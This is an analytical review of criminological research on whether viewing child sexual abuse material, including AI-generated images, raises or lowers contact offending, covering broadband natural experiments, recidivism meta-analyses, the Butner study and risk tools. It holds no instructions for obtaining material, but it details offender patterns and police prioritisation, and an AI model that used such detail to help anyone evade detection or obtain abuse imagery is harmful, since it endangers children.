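The recent figures are less reliable. Finkelhor and colleagues note that total reports to agencies have increased, which is evidence against the idea that people have become less willing to report. But that total covers every kind of maltreatment, so it could rise while reports of sexual abuse fell. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) explains that the total is also an estimate, because some states cannot say how many reports they turned away without an investigation.

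The cause of the decline in abuse is still unresolved. Finkelhor and Jones (2006), in *Why Have Child Maltreatment and Child Victimization Declined?*, favour three explanations: a strong economy, more police and social workers, and the spread of antidepressants, some of which reduce sexual desire. They also consider imprisonment, as the number of people in state prisons for sex crimes against children roughly tripled between 1986 and 1997. But abuse within families, for which courts imprison offenders less often, fell at least as much as other abuse. They mention the internet only in a list of further suggestions. Finkelhor and colleagues describe a later study of state policies and economic conditions from 1997 to 2020, which found none that was associated with the decline in sexual abuse.

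The internet cannot have started the decline, because few American homes were online in 1992, but it could later have helped to sustain the decline or slowed it. Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2011), in *Child Pornography Possessors*, note that child sexual abuse fell by 53% between 1992 and 2007, with no spike as CSAM spread online. They do not infer that CSAM had no effect. For example, more abusers may have been recording their offences, or the abuse may have shifted to children whom the national figures miss.

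How strongly the decline counts against escalation depends on what would have happened without online CSAM. The table shows how large a fall all other causes together would have had to produce by 2007 for the actual fall to be 53%.

| Assumed effect of online CSAM on the total amount of abuse | Fall that other causes must have produced |
|---|---|
| Doubled it | 77% |
| Raised it by half | 69% |
| Raised it by a tenth | 57% |
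| None | 53% |
| Cut it by a tenth | 48% |
| Cut it by half | 6% |

A doubling is hard to believe, because other causes would then have had to eliminate more than three-quarters of all abuse in 15 years. A halving is also hard to believe, because prosperity, policing and every other influence would then have had almost no combined effect. The rows in the middle are all plausible, and the national trend does not show which of them is correct.

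Even a serious effect on individual users might not show up in these figures. Wolak and colleagues cite data from police software suggesting that tens of thousands of Americans were downloading CSAM from file-sharing networks. Suppose there were 50,000 of them, and that each year the material led an extra 1% to commit a contact offence that an agency later confirmed. That would add 500 cases to the about 90,000 confirmed each year, an increase of 0.6%. Confirmed cases were falling by between 2% and 11% a year at the time, so nobody would have noticed the increase. The figures also mainly cover abuse by parents and other caregivers, and would leave out most offences by strangers.

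For the same reasons, the latest figures are weak evidence about the effect of generative AI. Substantiated sexual abuse fell by 10% between 2023 and 2024, when image generators were already in wide use, but this is only one year's change in agency counts, and the abuse often comes to light much later.

### How much repetition adds

Defenders of these studies reply that the same result has appeared in many countries with very different cultures, which they argue is unlikely to be a coincidence. *Real-life World Effects of Pornography*, an earlier review by Diamond, covers Denmark, Sweden, Germany, Japan, Shanghai and the United States, and the Czech study adds Hong Kong, Croatia and Finland.

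Repeating a study in several countries reduces random error but not errors the studies share. If each country's estimate has a random error of 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent estimates has an error of about 3. But if a shared flaw makes every estimate 10 points too favourable, the average is also 10 points too favourable. These studies share several flaws. They rely mostly on reported crime, do not measure pornography use, and compare periods in which much else changed. They are also not fully independent, because Diamond worked on many of them and several of the countries liberalised during the same cultural shift.

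The variety of the countries' circumstances matters more than the number of countries. Other violent crime rose in the Czech Republic and fell in Japan, but rape showed no lasting increase in either country. If pornography had a large harmful effect on every population, it should have been visible somewhere. Ferguson and Hartley (2009), who reviewed experiments and surveys as well as crime data, likewise found only slim evidence that pornography causes sexual aggression. These findings are a reason to doubt that pornography does great harm across whole populations, but they fall well short of showing that it prevents offences.

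National averages can also hide opposite effects on different people, as Kingston and Malamuth (2011) argue in *Problems with Aggregate Data and the Importance of Individual Differences*, a comment on the Czech study. If pornography made most men slightly less likely to offend and a few high-risk men much more likely to, the national rate might hardly change. In their *Rejoinder to Kingston and Malamuth (2011)*, Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss cite the classic 1950 paper on this problem, by the sociologist W. S. Robinson. He found that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. In the same way, a country with more pornography may have fewer sexual crimes even if the people who use the most pornography commit more of them.

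## Natural experiments with internet access

Broadband reached some towns years before it reached their neighbours, so researchers can compare crime in similar places with and without it, which national before-and-after figures don't allow. Like generative AI, broadband made sexual images of every kind, including CSAM, much quicker and cheaper to obtain in private. The two main studies of broadband and sex crime, from Norway and Germany, have conflicting findings about its effect on children.

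### Instrumental variables

Places that get broadband early tend to be denser, richer and better educated. Any of these differences could affect crime, so a simple comparison of places with and without broadband would be misleading. Economists therefore look for an instrument, something that affects access to broadband but has no other connection with crime, and use only the differences in access that it produces.

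In a hypothetical example, two groups of villages differ only in the length of their telephone wires. In the villages with short wires, 85% of households can get broadband and police record 9.8 sex crimes a year per 10,000 people, compared with 75% and 10 crimes in the villages with long wires. The crime rate is 0.2 lower where access is 10 percentage points higher, so each point of access appears to prevent 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.02, sex crimes a year per 10,000 people.

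This estimate is correct only if wire length affects crime solely through broadband. If villages with long wires are also more remote and have fewer police, the estimate will wrongly include the effects of remoteness and policing. Researchers can check that an instrument such as wire length changes access, but they can't fully test whether it affects crime in some other way. The estimate also describes only households whose access depended on the wires, and may not hold for those that would have had broadband, or gone without it, regardless.

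### Norway's roll-out

A Norwegian public programme installed broadband access points between 2000 and 2008, but limited funding delayed access in some municipalities. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2012), in *Broadband Internet*, used this staggered roll-out as an instrument for internet use. They found that greater internet use led to substantially more reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

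They considered three ways this could happen. The reporting effect is a change in how many victims go to the police, for instance because they have found a support group online. It changes the number of recorded crimes but not the number committed. The matching effect is a change in how often potential offenders and victims meet. The internet could raise or lower this, since it helps offenders find victims but also keeps people at home. The direct effect is a change in a person's inclination to offend, for example because of pornography.

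Bhuller and colleagues tested the reporting effect with data on individual reporting behaviour, police investigations, charges and convictions, and found no sign that it explained the increase. They concluded that the direct effect was positive and "non-negligible". They suggested that people viewing more pornography may be the reason, but this is an inference. Writing about the study on the political science site Good Authority, the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted their remark that most existing knowledge about the effect of pornography was "either circumstantial or anecdotal".

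The result for child abuse is weaker than the result for rape. The version that Gelman discussed estimated that each additional percentage point of internet use added 0.14 rapes and 0.16 cases of child sexual abuse per 100,000 people. That version described the estimates for rape and for sex crime overall as precise, but not the one for child abuse. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) summarises the version published in 2013 as finding that broadband had no effect on child abuse. However, an imprecise estimate is compatible with either a real increase or no effect. The Norwegian study is therefore evidence that the internet led to more rape, but it provides little evidence on whether the internet increased or reduced child abuse.

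### Germany's telephone exchanges

Early German broadband ran over copper telephone wires and did not work over long distances. Municipalities more than 4,200 metres from the nearest exchange generally needed new cables, which were slow and expensive to lay. Engineers had planned the network in the 1960s for voice calls, whose quality did not depend on the length of the wire, but their decisions affected which villages could get broadband forty years later.

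Nolte used this limit as an instrument. The study compared municipalities that had no exchange of their own and shared one elsewhere, some within 4,200 metres of it and others beyond. It measured how recorded crime in each changed between 1996–99, before broadband, and 2005–08. The analysis of child sexual abuse covered 970 municipalities in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and Lower Saxony.

Nolte estimates that each additional percentage point of broadband availability led to 0.059 fewer recorded cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 people. The study found no statistically significant effect on rape or homicide. Police cases involving illegal pornography increased with broadband, but the increase was statistically significant only in 2007–08. In Lower Saxony, more than 90% of these cases clearly involved children. Nolte concludes that some potential offenders viewed CSAM instead of abusing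 a child.

Nolte found no fall in other crimes, which would be expected if broadband had reduced abuse by keeping people at home. When Nolte left out Lower Saxony, where people could report crimes online from 2007, the estimated reduction in child abuse grew to 0.086. This suggests that easier reporting may have hidden part of the fall. Nolte could not test whether offenders used the internet to find victims, but argues that if they did, the protective effect of viewing must have been larger than the estimate.

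The increase in illegal-pornography cases fits substitution, but it has other possible explanations. Police can trace people who download CSAM more easily than people who keep it on paper or tape, so cases would rise with broadband even if use did not. An arrest for images can also stop a man who is abusing a child. Policing could therefore produce both more image cases and less abuse, even if nobody replaced one offence with the other.

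Nolte suggests that substitution occurred mainly among relatives and acquaintances of the child's family. That would be surprising, since abuse at home is already so easy for the offender. Nolte's evidence is indirect. Police solved a growing share of child abuse cases everywhere, but the share grew more in municipalities with less broadband. Nolte assumes that police solve cases more easily when the offender knows the family, and infers that such offenders had become less common where broadband was better. But many other things could affect the share of cases that police solve.

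### Checking the magnitudes

An effect per percentage point sounds small, so it helps to scale it up to a country's whole increase. Gelman multiplied the Norwegian estimates by 50, roughly the number of percentage points by which internet use had risen. The German estimates can be multiplied by 84, because the average share of households able to get broadband rose from zero to 84%. The table converts both countries' figures to cases per 100,000 people.

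| Offence | Effect of one percentage point | Effect of the whole increase | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape, Norway | +0.14 | +7 | About 15 |
| Child sexual abuse, Norway | +0.16 | +8 | About 25 |
| Rape, Germany | +0.07 (not significant) | +6 | About 3 |
| Child sexual abuse, Germany | −0.59 | −50 | About 10 |

Gelman calculated that, on the Norwegian figures, the internet would be responsible for about half of all recorded rapes and a third of recorded child sexual abuse. These effects are possible but extraordinarily large for a single cause. Gelman did not try to evaluate the study in detail, but wanted a simple plot of the data showing which places accounted for the result.

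The German estimate for child abuse is too large to hold for the whole population. It implies that broadband prevented 50 cases per 100,000 people, when police were recording only about 10. Recorded abuse rose slightly between the two periods, so the estimate also implies that it would have reached six times its earlier level without broadband. The effect per user would have to be even larger, because some households that could get broadband did not buy it.

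The estimate comes from rural municipalities and, strictly, applies to households that could get broadband only because their wires were short enough. One possible defence of it is that the effect on these households could be much larger than average. But if the effect did not spread to other households, the estimate would require people in these households to have been committing at least 59 recorded offences per 100,000 people a year, six times the average rate, and broadband to have prevented all of them. There is no obvious reason why people living at a particular distance from a telephone exchange would commit so much abuse.

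Chance is a better explanation for the size of the estimate. In the child abuse sample, lying beyond 4,200 metres reduced broadband availability by only 4.8 percentage points. The result is therefore based on a difference of about 0.28 recorded cases a year per 10,000 people (0.059 × 4.8), or about one case every 35 years in a village of 1,000.

Dividing by such a small gap in access also magnifies errors. If the two groups of municipalities differed by 0.1 cases per 10,000 people for some unrelated reason, the calculation would attribute 0.02 cases per 10,000 to each point of access. Over the whole roll-out, that adds up to 1.7 cases per 10,000, nearly twice the original rate of recorded abuse.

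The German estimate has a standard error of 0.029, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved it. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a reduction of about 0.116 cases per point to one of 0.002. For the whole population, the reduction must be below about 0.011, because a larger one would prevent more abuse than police had recorded.

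A study with this much noise could easily miss even a large benefit. Suppose each point of broadband prevented 0.005 cases per 10,000 people, which would cut recorded child abuse by 44% over the whole roll-out. The study would then have about a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Every significant estimate would be at least 11 times the size of the true effect, and almost a third would wrongly show an increase.

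The German finding of no effect on rape is just as uncertain. For each point, its confidence interval runs from about 0.08 fewer rapes per 10,000 people to 0.09 more. Norway's estimate, an increase of 0.014 in the same units, is well inside that range, so the two studies don't contradict each other on rape, although people often present them as opposites. They do differ on child abuse, where the Norwegian estimate, itself imprecise, falls just outside the German interval.

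### How the German result changes with the method

Nolte repeated the analysis in several ways, and the estimated reduction in child abuse ranged from 0.023 to 0.10 cases per point. Even the smallest estimate would amount to 1.9 fewer cases per 10,000 people over the roll-out, twice the recorded rate. All the estimates show a reduction, which is some evidence that it is real. But they mostly use the same municipalities and crime records, so a fluke in the data would affect them all.

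The direction of the estimated effect also depends on using the instrument. When Nolte compared changes in crime with broadband availability without it, the estimated effect on child abuse was a reduction of 0.002 cases per point, too small to distinguish from zero. This estimate is about ten times as precise as the one using the instrument, but it is open to the biases the instrument is supposed to remove.

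To check the instrument, Nolte tested whether abuse trends in the near and distant municipalities already differed between 1996 and 1999. The difference was not statistically significant, which Nolte takes as support for a causal interpretation. But the estimated increase in abuse was 0.14 cases per 10,000 people larger in the distant municipalities, which is half the later difference of 0.28 and in the same direction. The standard error was 0.29, so the test would probably have missed an earlier difference as large as the later one.

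An earlier draft, *Sex Crime, Murder, and Broadband Internet Expansion* (Nolte, 2016), reached a very different overall conclusion. Like the 2017 version, it found less child abuse in municipalities with better broadband, but it also found more child abuse and rape in neighbouring ones. Some abuse could have moved to neighbouring municipalities, because offenders travel and the average municipality had a radius of only about 3 kilometres. Overall, Nolte attributed almost half of the rise in recorded sex crime to broadband, mostly because of rape and illegal-pornography offences. The main results of the 2017 version do not include the effects on neighbouring municipalities.

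The same author, under a new surname, later published the study in a journal as *The internet effects on sex crime offenses* (Diegmann, 2019). Diegmann again reports a substitution effect on sex crime and finds that neither reporting nor matching explains it. In the 2017 version, the reduction in sex crime as a whole was not statistically significant. Journal publication adds some confidence in the method, but the 2017 figures are still a poor basis for estimating how much abuse any kind of image could prevent.

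### American studies of pornography and rape

The same disagreement exists in research on the United States, where the outcome is rape and the material is mostly adult pornography. Kendall (2007) compared states as internet access spread between 1998 and 2003. Rape fell more where access grew faster, but other crimes did not follow this pattern. The reduction was mostly among offenders aged 15 to 19, who often lived with their parents and so gained most from viewing pornography privately. Kendall concluded that pornography and rape are substitutes.

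The age pattern is the best part of this evidence, because a general improvement in a state's economy or policing would not obviously affect teenagers most. Kendall's method accounted for permanent differences between states. But without an instrument comparable to the German wires, it could not rule out other changes that reduced rape by young men in states where the internet spread quickly.

Gibbons and Rossi (2021) studied a much shorter event, a worldwide YouTube outage in October 2018. They found that rapes in the United States increased in the following 24 hours, and argued that this was most likely because people had turned to pornography instead. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, cite this study among the research that plausibly links pornography to rape.

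An outage is useful evidence because nobody chose its timing with crime in mind. However, this was a single event, and anything else unusual about that day could have affected the result. Losing YouTube also changed what people did with their time, which can itself affect violence, as Dahl and DellaVigna found for films. Even if pornography was responsible, an effect lasting a day may not persist over years of access.

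### Age-verification laws

Twenty-five American states have passed laws since 2023 requiring pornography websites to verify that their visitors are at least 18. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors there. Because the blocks began on different dates, Brown and colleagues could compare people in newly affected states with people elsewhere, using browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 internet users.

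Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 leading adult sites before the blocks, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws, so those hours were unaffected. Another 30 stayed on restricted sites because users got around the restrictions. About 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones, and people stopped spending the other 10 on adult sites altogether. The pattern held over the two months studied.

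Users tended to stay on the restricted sites even though free and very similar alternatives were available. Of the 50 hours affected, three times as many stayed on the restricted sites as moved to a competitor. If people are this reluctant to switch from one source of ordinary pornography to another, users of real CSAM may not readily switch to synthetic images. The comparison is loose, though, because the laws made one supply harder to reach, whereas generative AI has made a new one easier to reach.

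The figures come from adults who agreed to let a company monitor their browsing. The panel recorded no private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most people view pornography on phones. The researchers found a smaller reduction among people aged 18 to 24 than among those aged 25 to 44, but a larger one on desktop computers in homes with children. So they could not say whether minors, whom the laws were meant to protect, responded more or less than adults.

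Researchers could in principle use these laws as a natural experiment on sex crime, but so far they have concentrated on internet use. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* examines changes in online traffic after one state's law, and the other studies that Brown and colleagues discuss measure searches or website visits. None of these studies examines the laws' effect on sex crime.

Such a study would probably find little even if pornography had an effect, because the laws reduced viewing by only about 10%. Finding no effect would therefore be weak evidence that pornography is harmless.

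### Broadband as a stand-in for generative AI

Besides changing the supply of images, broadband let offenders contact children and one another, helped victims find support, altered how people spent their evenings and gave police new ways to trace offences. A study of broadband estimates the combined effect of these changes. Most of them had already happened when generative AI arrived, because nearly everyone in these countries was already online.

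The Norwegian result could therefore overstate the effect of synthetic images if part of the increase in sex crime came from offenders meeting victims online. Nolte argues that the German result could understate a protective effect for the same reason. Generative AI also has its own matching effect, through blackmail with fabricated images, and broadband studies from the 2000s cannot measure it.

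The images differ too, since most of the pornography people got through broadband showed adults. Nolte's data on illegal pornography are more relevant, but they are counts of police cases and do not measure how many people used the material or how often.

CSAM was also much harder to get before broadband than before image generators. Before broadband, someone who wanted it often had to find a supplier or wait on a slow connection. By the time image generators appeared, existing users could already get it free online, so the generators may have eased access less for them than for new users. The broadband studies do not separate existing users from new ones.

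Broadband is still useful for showing how hard it is to measure the effect of a surge in sexual images on child abuse. It greatly increased the supply of these images within a few years, but the best available methods have not established whether abuse rose or fell as a result, even though researchers had local records and a usable instrumental variable. This is a reason to doubt any claim that a few years of crime figures show a clear effect of AI CSAM on contact offending.

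### Designing a study of generative AI

A comparable study would need an event that changed access to image generators in some places for reasons unrelated to child abuse. A privacy ruling that closed a general-purpose service in one country might qualify. A new law against AI CSAM would be less suitable, because governments may pass such laws when police are already paying more attention to child abuse, and that attention would itself increase recorded offences.

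Researchers would next have to show that the event changed how many people used AI CSAM. Anonymous surveys before and after the event could estimate the change, but publicity about the event might make respondents less willing to admit use. The American blocks suggest that many users would get around any restriction, leaving only a small difference to study.

They would also need to know when each offence took place. Nolte's German figures count an offence in the year it was reported, even if it happened long before. *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, a study of police records in large American cities, offers a way to separate changes in reporting from changes in crime. It found that the #MeToo movement persistently increased reporting, particularly by juveniles and of old incidents, and also deterred sex crime. A simple count of reports could have made offending appear to rise over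 the same period.

Even with good dates, the effect on contact offences could be too small to detect. Suppose police in a country record 20,000 contact offences a year, 1,000 of them committed by users of AI CSAM. If closing a service stops a tenth of these users from using the material, and the material had been changing each user's risk of offending by about a fifth, the annual total would change by about 20 offences. Chance alone would typically move it by about 140.

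It would be more practical to start with searches for real CSAM, because they are far more numerous than contact offences and computers record when each one occurs. If searches rose when a synthetic-image service closed and fell when it reopened, that would be good evidence that synthetic images were replacing real ones for some users. To learn whether those users also committed fewer contact offences, researchers would have to follow individuals, preferably including many who were already at high risk.

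## Contact offending among people caught with abuse images

Researchers can follow people most easily once the police have caught them, because courts keep records of their earlier and later offences. Researchers have gathered data on more than 25,000 people who had committed CSAM offences, nearly all of them men. Estimates of the share who had already committed a contact offence run from 1% to 85%. The share with a new contact offence on record about five years later averages between 0.7% and 2%.

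### Earlier contact offences

Seto, Hanson and Babchishin (2011), in *Contact sexual offending by men with online sexual offenses*, pooled the early research. Across 21 samples, 12% of 4,464 online offenders had an official record of a contact offence when police caught them. In six studies with self-reports, 55% of 523 offenders admitted to one. The official figure is a minimum, because many victims never tell anyone. But the self-reports came from a much smaller group who may have been unusual, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much the records miss. *Prioritizing Indecent Image Offenders*, a review of how police choose between suspects, uses 12% and 55% as its lower and upper estimates.

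The highest estimate comes from a federal prison at Butner, North Carolina. *The 'Butner Study' Redux* (Bourke and Hernandez, 2009) covered 155 men convicted of possessing, receiving or distributing CSAM who had volunteered for an 18-month residential treatment programme. At sentencing, the authorities knew of contact offences by 40 of the men, or 26%. By the end of treatment, 131, or 85%, had admitted at least one. The number of known victims rose from 75 to 1,777, although the number per man varied so widely that a few men probably account for much of the increase.

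The programme encouraged disclosure. The men lived together in one unit, where staff expected them to hold one another to account. They listed victims by initials or numbers, which reduced their fear of prosecution. About half also took a polygraph test, which records physical signs of stress while the person answers questions. Bourke and Hernandez argue that offenders usually understate their crimes. They add that these men could not earn parole by confessing, because the federal system had abolished it. The polygraph examiners also found no sign of exaggeration. These are good reasons to believe that the men had hidden a great deal of abuse, but nobody could check a list of anonymous victims, and scientists dispute how well the polygraph detects lies.

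One of the study's claims is much weaker. Bourke and Hernandez state that tests verified fewer than 2% of the men with no known history (two of 115) as "just pictures" cases. But only nine of the 24 men who still denied any contact offence at the end of treatment took the polygraph. Two passed, and the 15 who weren't tested could not have been verified.

The researchers also left out 46 men who had spent less than six months in the programme. Even if none of them had abused a child, the rate would be 131 out of 201, or 65%. Contact offending was therefore very common among the men who entered this programme, but it may have been less common among CSAM offenders who refused treatment or never went to prison. Bourke and Hernandez acknowledge that they don't know how volunteers differ from those who didn't volunteer.

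### Reoffending after arrest

The lowest estimate of earlier contact offending comes from *The consumption of Internet child pornography and violent and sex offending* (Endrass, Urbaniok and colleagues, 2009), which examined 231 men whom Swiss police had traced in 2002 through the customer records of a commercial website. Two of them (1%) had a previous conviction for a contact offence. Over the next six years, courts convicted six of the men of another image offence and none of a contact offence. Including charges and open investigations, the totals were nine men for new image offences and two for new contact offences.

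Endrass and colleagues found that few men who used CSAM but had never committed a contact offence were caught abusing a child. They conclude that CSAM use alone is not a risk factor for contact offences, at least in these men, but the study can't establish this without a comparison group of similar men who did not use CSAM. Finding no convictions in a sample of 231 is also compatible with a true conviction rate of up to about 1.3%.

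Larger reviews have since produced similar figures. *A meta-analysis of recidivism rates among individuals who commit child sexual exploitation* (Baskurt, Babchishin and colleagues, 2025) combined 30 samples from Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. *Recidivism rates among online child sexual exploitation material offenders* (2025), by researchers at King's College London, University College London and the Metropolitan Police, pooled 21 studies.

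| Study | People followed | Follow-up | New contact offence | New image offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seto, Hanson and Babchishin | 1,247 | 1.5 to 6 years | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Endrass and colleagues (convictions) | 231 | 6 years | 0% | 2.6% |
| Baskurt and colleagues (official records) | 18,543 for contact, 13,522 for images | About 5 years | 1.5% | 4.1% |
| *Recidivism rates among online child sexual exploitation material offenders* | 15,077 | About 4 years | 0.7% | 3.1% |

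These averages combine image-only offenders, who have no known contact offence, with dual offenders, who have committed both image and contact offences. In Baskurt and colleagues' analysis, 0.6% of image-only offenders had a new contact offence on record after about five years, compared with 8.8% of dual offenders. *Temporal Order of Sexual Offending Is Risk-Relevant* (Babchishin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a British study with an average follow-up of 13 years, in which 3% of 584 image-only offenders and 9% of 106 dual offenders had a new conviction for a contact offence.

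Babchishin and colleagues note that 1% to 2% of men convicted of non-sexual crimes commit a sexual offence within five years. Image-only offenders are not unusually dangerous by that standard, but men convicted of crimes such as burglary or assault are a poor comparison because they tend to break more rules in general. Men with the same sexual interest in children who do not use CSAM would be a better comparison, though they rarely appear in court records.

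Baskurt and colleagues regard the low rate among image-only offenders as evidence against escalation, which they call the "gateway" hypothesis. Their conclusion is well supported as a forecast of what convicted image-only offenders will do next, but less convincing as a test of whether CSAM use leads to abuse. A man who moved from images to abuse before his arrest counts as a dual offender if police discover both, so the image-only group contains only people who had not escalated or whose escalation went undetected. Arrest also changes behaviour. A man under supervision who has lost his job, privacy and contact with children may not do what he would have done if nobody had caught him.

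### Why the estimates differ so widely

Much of the variation comes from offences that police never discover, especially image offences. In the four self-report samples, Baskurt and colleagues found that 38% of people had used CSAM again, about nine times the official rate. The rates ranged from 10% in an anonymous American survey to 86% in a German treatment project. Many of these people had sought help because they were struggling to stop, so the gap reflects who took part as well as the offences police missed.

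Contact offences seem less likely than CSAM use to go undetected, since a victim may report them. *Individuals under voluntary treatment with sexual interest in minors*, a study of German patients, found that 39% of one group returned to CSAM, against about 3% of convicted people in official records. Among patients who had already abused a child, 14% committed another contact offence, close to the known rate of 15% for convicted contact offenders. These two contact figures are weak evidence about image-only offenders.

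If police caught only one in ten men who commit a new contact offence, the true rate among image-only offenders would be about 6%, not 0.6%. The same correction would raise the rate among dual offenders to 88%, which is hard to believe, so the correction is unlikely to be nearly that large for both groups. It could still be large for image-only offenders, because police may watch known abusers more closely and catch more of them.

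Researchers can also mistake old offences for new ones. Eke, Seto and Williams (2010) followed 201 registered Canadian offenders for an average of 5.9 years. Police charged 6% of them with a new contact offence against a child and a further 3% with earlier contact offences that had only just been discovered. A researcher who counted by the date of the charge would have recorded 9% rather than 6%.

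Measured reoffending rates also depend on the kind of record a study uses. In Baskurt and colleagues' analysis, rates of any new sexual offence were about 15% in studies that counted charges, 6% in those that counted convictions and 4.5% in those that counted arrests. An arrest normally precedes a conviction, so the arrest rate should have been higher than the conviction rate. It was probably lower because two of the three arrest studies came from the United States, where records are less consistent between states. In the Swiss study, both men with a suspected new contact offence had been acquitted of the original image offence, so researchers who followed only convicted men would have found no new contact offences.

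Police priorities affect who enters these studies. Police have more suspects than they can investigate, so they favour cases in which a child may be in danger. To identify these cases, British police use the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool, which uses details of a suspect and his offences to estimate how likely he is to have committed a contact offence. In an invented example, 500 of 10,000 CSAM users, or 5%, have abused a child. Police arrest 30% of those 500 and 9% of the other 9,500. Of the 1,005 men arrested, 150 have abused a child, so a study of arrested men would put the rate at 15%, three times the true rate.

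How the men were selected may explain much of the difference between the Swiss and Butner findings. The Swiss police identified men from a list of customers, regardless of whether they had access to children. The Butner men had received federal prison sentences and then volunteered for intensive treatment. Neither group represents all CSAM users, most of whom the police have never identified.

### Several explanations for the same overlap

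Even a perfect count of CSAM users who have also committed contact offences would not show whether the images cause abuse. The table gives four hypothetical explanations for the same finding, that 120 of 1,000 CSAM users have committed a contact offence.

| Explanation | Users who committed a contact offence | Of these, used images first | Would have committed one without images |
|---|---|---|---|
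| Images cause most of the abuse | 120 | 120 | 10 |
| Abuse comes first, and images follow | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| One sexual interest leads to both | 120 | 100 | 120 |
| Images replace some abuse | 120 | 100 | 160 |

Studies of offenders can estimate the first column of numbers and sometimes the second. The dispute over substitution and escalation is about the last column, which nobody can observe. In the first row, removing the images would prevent 110 men from abusing a child. In the second and third it would prevent none, and in the fourth it would add 40 offenders. A high overlap such as Butner's is therefore not evidence against substitution, nor is a low one evidence for it.

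Good independent evidence supports sexual interest in children as part of the explanation for why some people commit both kinds of offence. *Internet Facilitated Sexual Offending*, a review by the US Justice Department's sex offender office (SMART), reports that the link between CSAM offending and paedophilia is strong enough that psychiatrists may use the offending as evidence for a diagnosis. Contact offenders who have also committed CSAM offences are more likely to be paedophilic than those who have not. A shared sexual interest would produce some overlap even if images had no effect on behaviour, but it does not rule out an additional effect.

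### Which offence came first

Viewing CSAM cannot have led someone to start abusing children if the abuse came first. Bourke and Hernandez report that the vast majority of men in the Butner programme said they had committed contact offences before looking for CSAM online. Bourke and Hernandez considered it "presumptuous" to conclude that the internet had caused the offending.

The men's ages weaken this evidence. They were about 41 on average in the early 2000s, so most had reached adulthood before CSAM was easy to find online. Any abuse they committed in their teens or twenties almost had to come before they viewed CSAM online. It is also unclear from their accounts whether they had seen printed CSAM earlier. Someone who grows up with the internet or image generators could easily encounter images before having any opportunity to abuse a child.

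Babchishin and colleagues used criminal records rather than memories. They followed 387 Canadian men with CSAM offences for an average of 20 years from their first sexual offence. They then selected 85 men whose first two recorded sexual offences included at least one CSAM offence. Of these, 40 had committed two CSAM offences, 35 had committed a contact offence and then a CSAM offence, and 10 had committed a CSAM offence and then a contact offence.

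The sample does not establish that moving from abuse to images is three and a half times as common as the reverse, because every man in it had a CSAM offence. A man who started with images was eligible whatever he did next, but one who started with a contact offence was eligible only if police also caught him with CSAM. The sample therefore includes many men who moved from contact offences to images and leaves out contact offenders who never did.

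In the study, 255 men had a first recorded sexual offence that involved CSAM. The next contact or image offence on record was a contact offence for 10 of them (4%) and another image offence for 40 (16%). The other 205 had no later offence of either kind on record. Detected escalation to contact offending was therefore uncommon over a long period.

This count may miss some escalation. When police discovered image and contact offences at the same time, the researchers recorded the more serious one, so a man who viewed CSAM for years before abusing a child would appear to have started with abuse. The records also list offences in the order they were discovered, which may differ from the order in which they were committed.

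The 10 men who moved from images to abuse had more signs of alcohol problems than the 40 who kept to images. Three of the 10 had been charged with drunk driving, compared with two of the 40. This would fit the idea that poor self-control leads men with an existing interest to commit abuse, but 10 men are too few to establish it.

### Image-only and dual offenders

*Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences* (Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin, 2026) compared 238 image-only offenders in British Columbia with 94 dual offenders, who had also committed contact offences, and combined the results with an earlier meta-analysis. Dual offenders had more previous offences, by 0.44 standard deviations, and more access to potential victims, by 0.34. They also showed less concern for others and identified more with children emotionally. The earlier meta-analysis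 had also found that dual offenders had more sexual interest in children, by 0.5 standard deviations.

These differences fit Seto's Motivation-Facilitation Model, which attributes an offence to a motive, weak restraints and an opportunity, but they are modest. The difference of 0.34 in access to children means that a randomly chosen dual offender would have more access than a randomly chosen image-only offender only about 60% of the time. The difference in previous violent offences is larger, at 0.78, partly because the researchers counted contact sexual offences as violent, and all dual offenders have by definition committed a contact offence.

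Some image-only offenders may have lacked the opportunity to abuse a child. Both of the Butner men who passed the polygraph said they would have been at risk of doing so if they had had access to one. "Image-only" therefore describes someone's known offences so far, and a new job or a new partner with children could change the risk.

Psychologists have built risk tools from such differences. The best known for this group, the Child Pornography Offender Risk Tool (CPORT), gives one point for each of seven items. *Toward a new tool for risk-assessment* lists them: being under 36 at the time of the investigation, a criminal record, trouble while on conditional release, a previous contact offence, a sexual interest in children, and two items on whether boys outnumber girls in the offender's collection. A score of 0 or 1 indicates low risk, and 5 or more indicates high risk.

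The risk assessment tool CPORT predicts reoffending moderately well. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* (D'Urso and Giuliani, 2026) reviewed 29 studies of online and contact offenders, including one that tested CPORT on 132 voluntary patients. Given one patient who later committed a contact offence and one who did not, a version of CPORT would score the first higher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure for a return to CSAM was 63%. Among patients who had already abused a child, an older tool designed for contact offenders predicted new contact offences no better than chance.

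Even a better tool would work poorly for image-only offenders, because so few have a new contact offence on record. About six in 1,000 would have one within five years. A tool that correctly flagged four of those six, and wrongly flagged a quarter of the other men, would flag about 250 in total. Baskurt and colleagues nevertheless recommend using such tools to reserve long sentences and intensive supervision for people at higher risk. That is a sensible use of limited resources, as long as courts do not treat a high score as a prediction that a particular man will abuse a child.

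### If cheap AI CSAM adds image-only offenders

The official records that Baskurt and colleagues analysed end in 2021, before the first reports of AI CSAM. Their rates therefore describe people who used real CSAM, and applying them to people convicted over synthetic images assumes that the two groups are alike.

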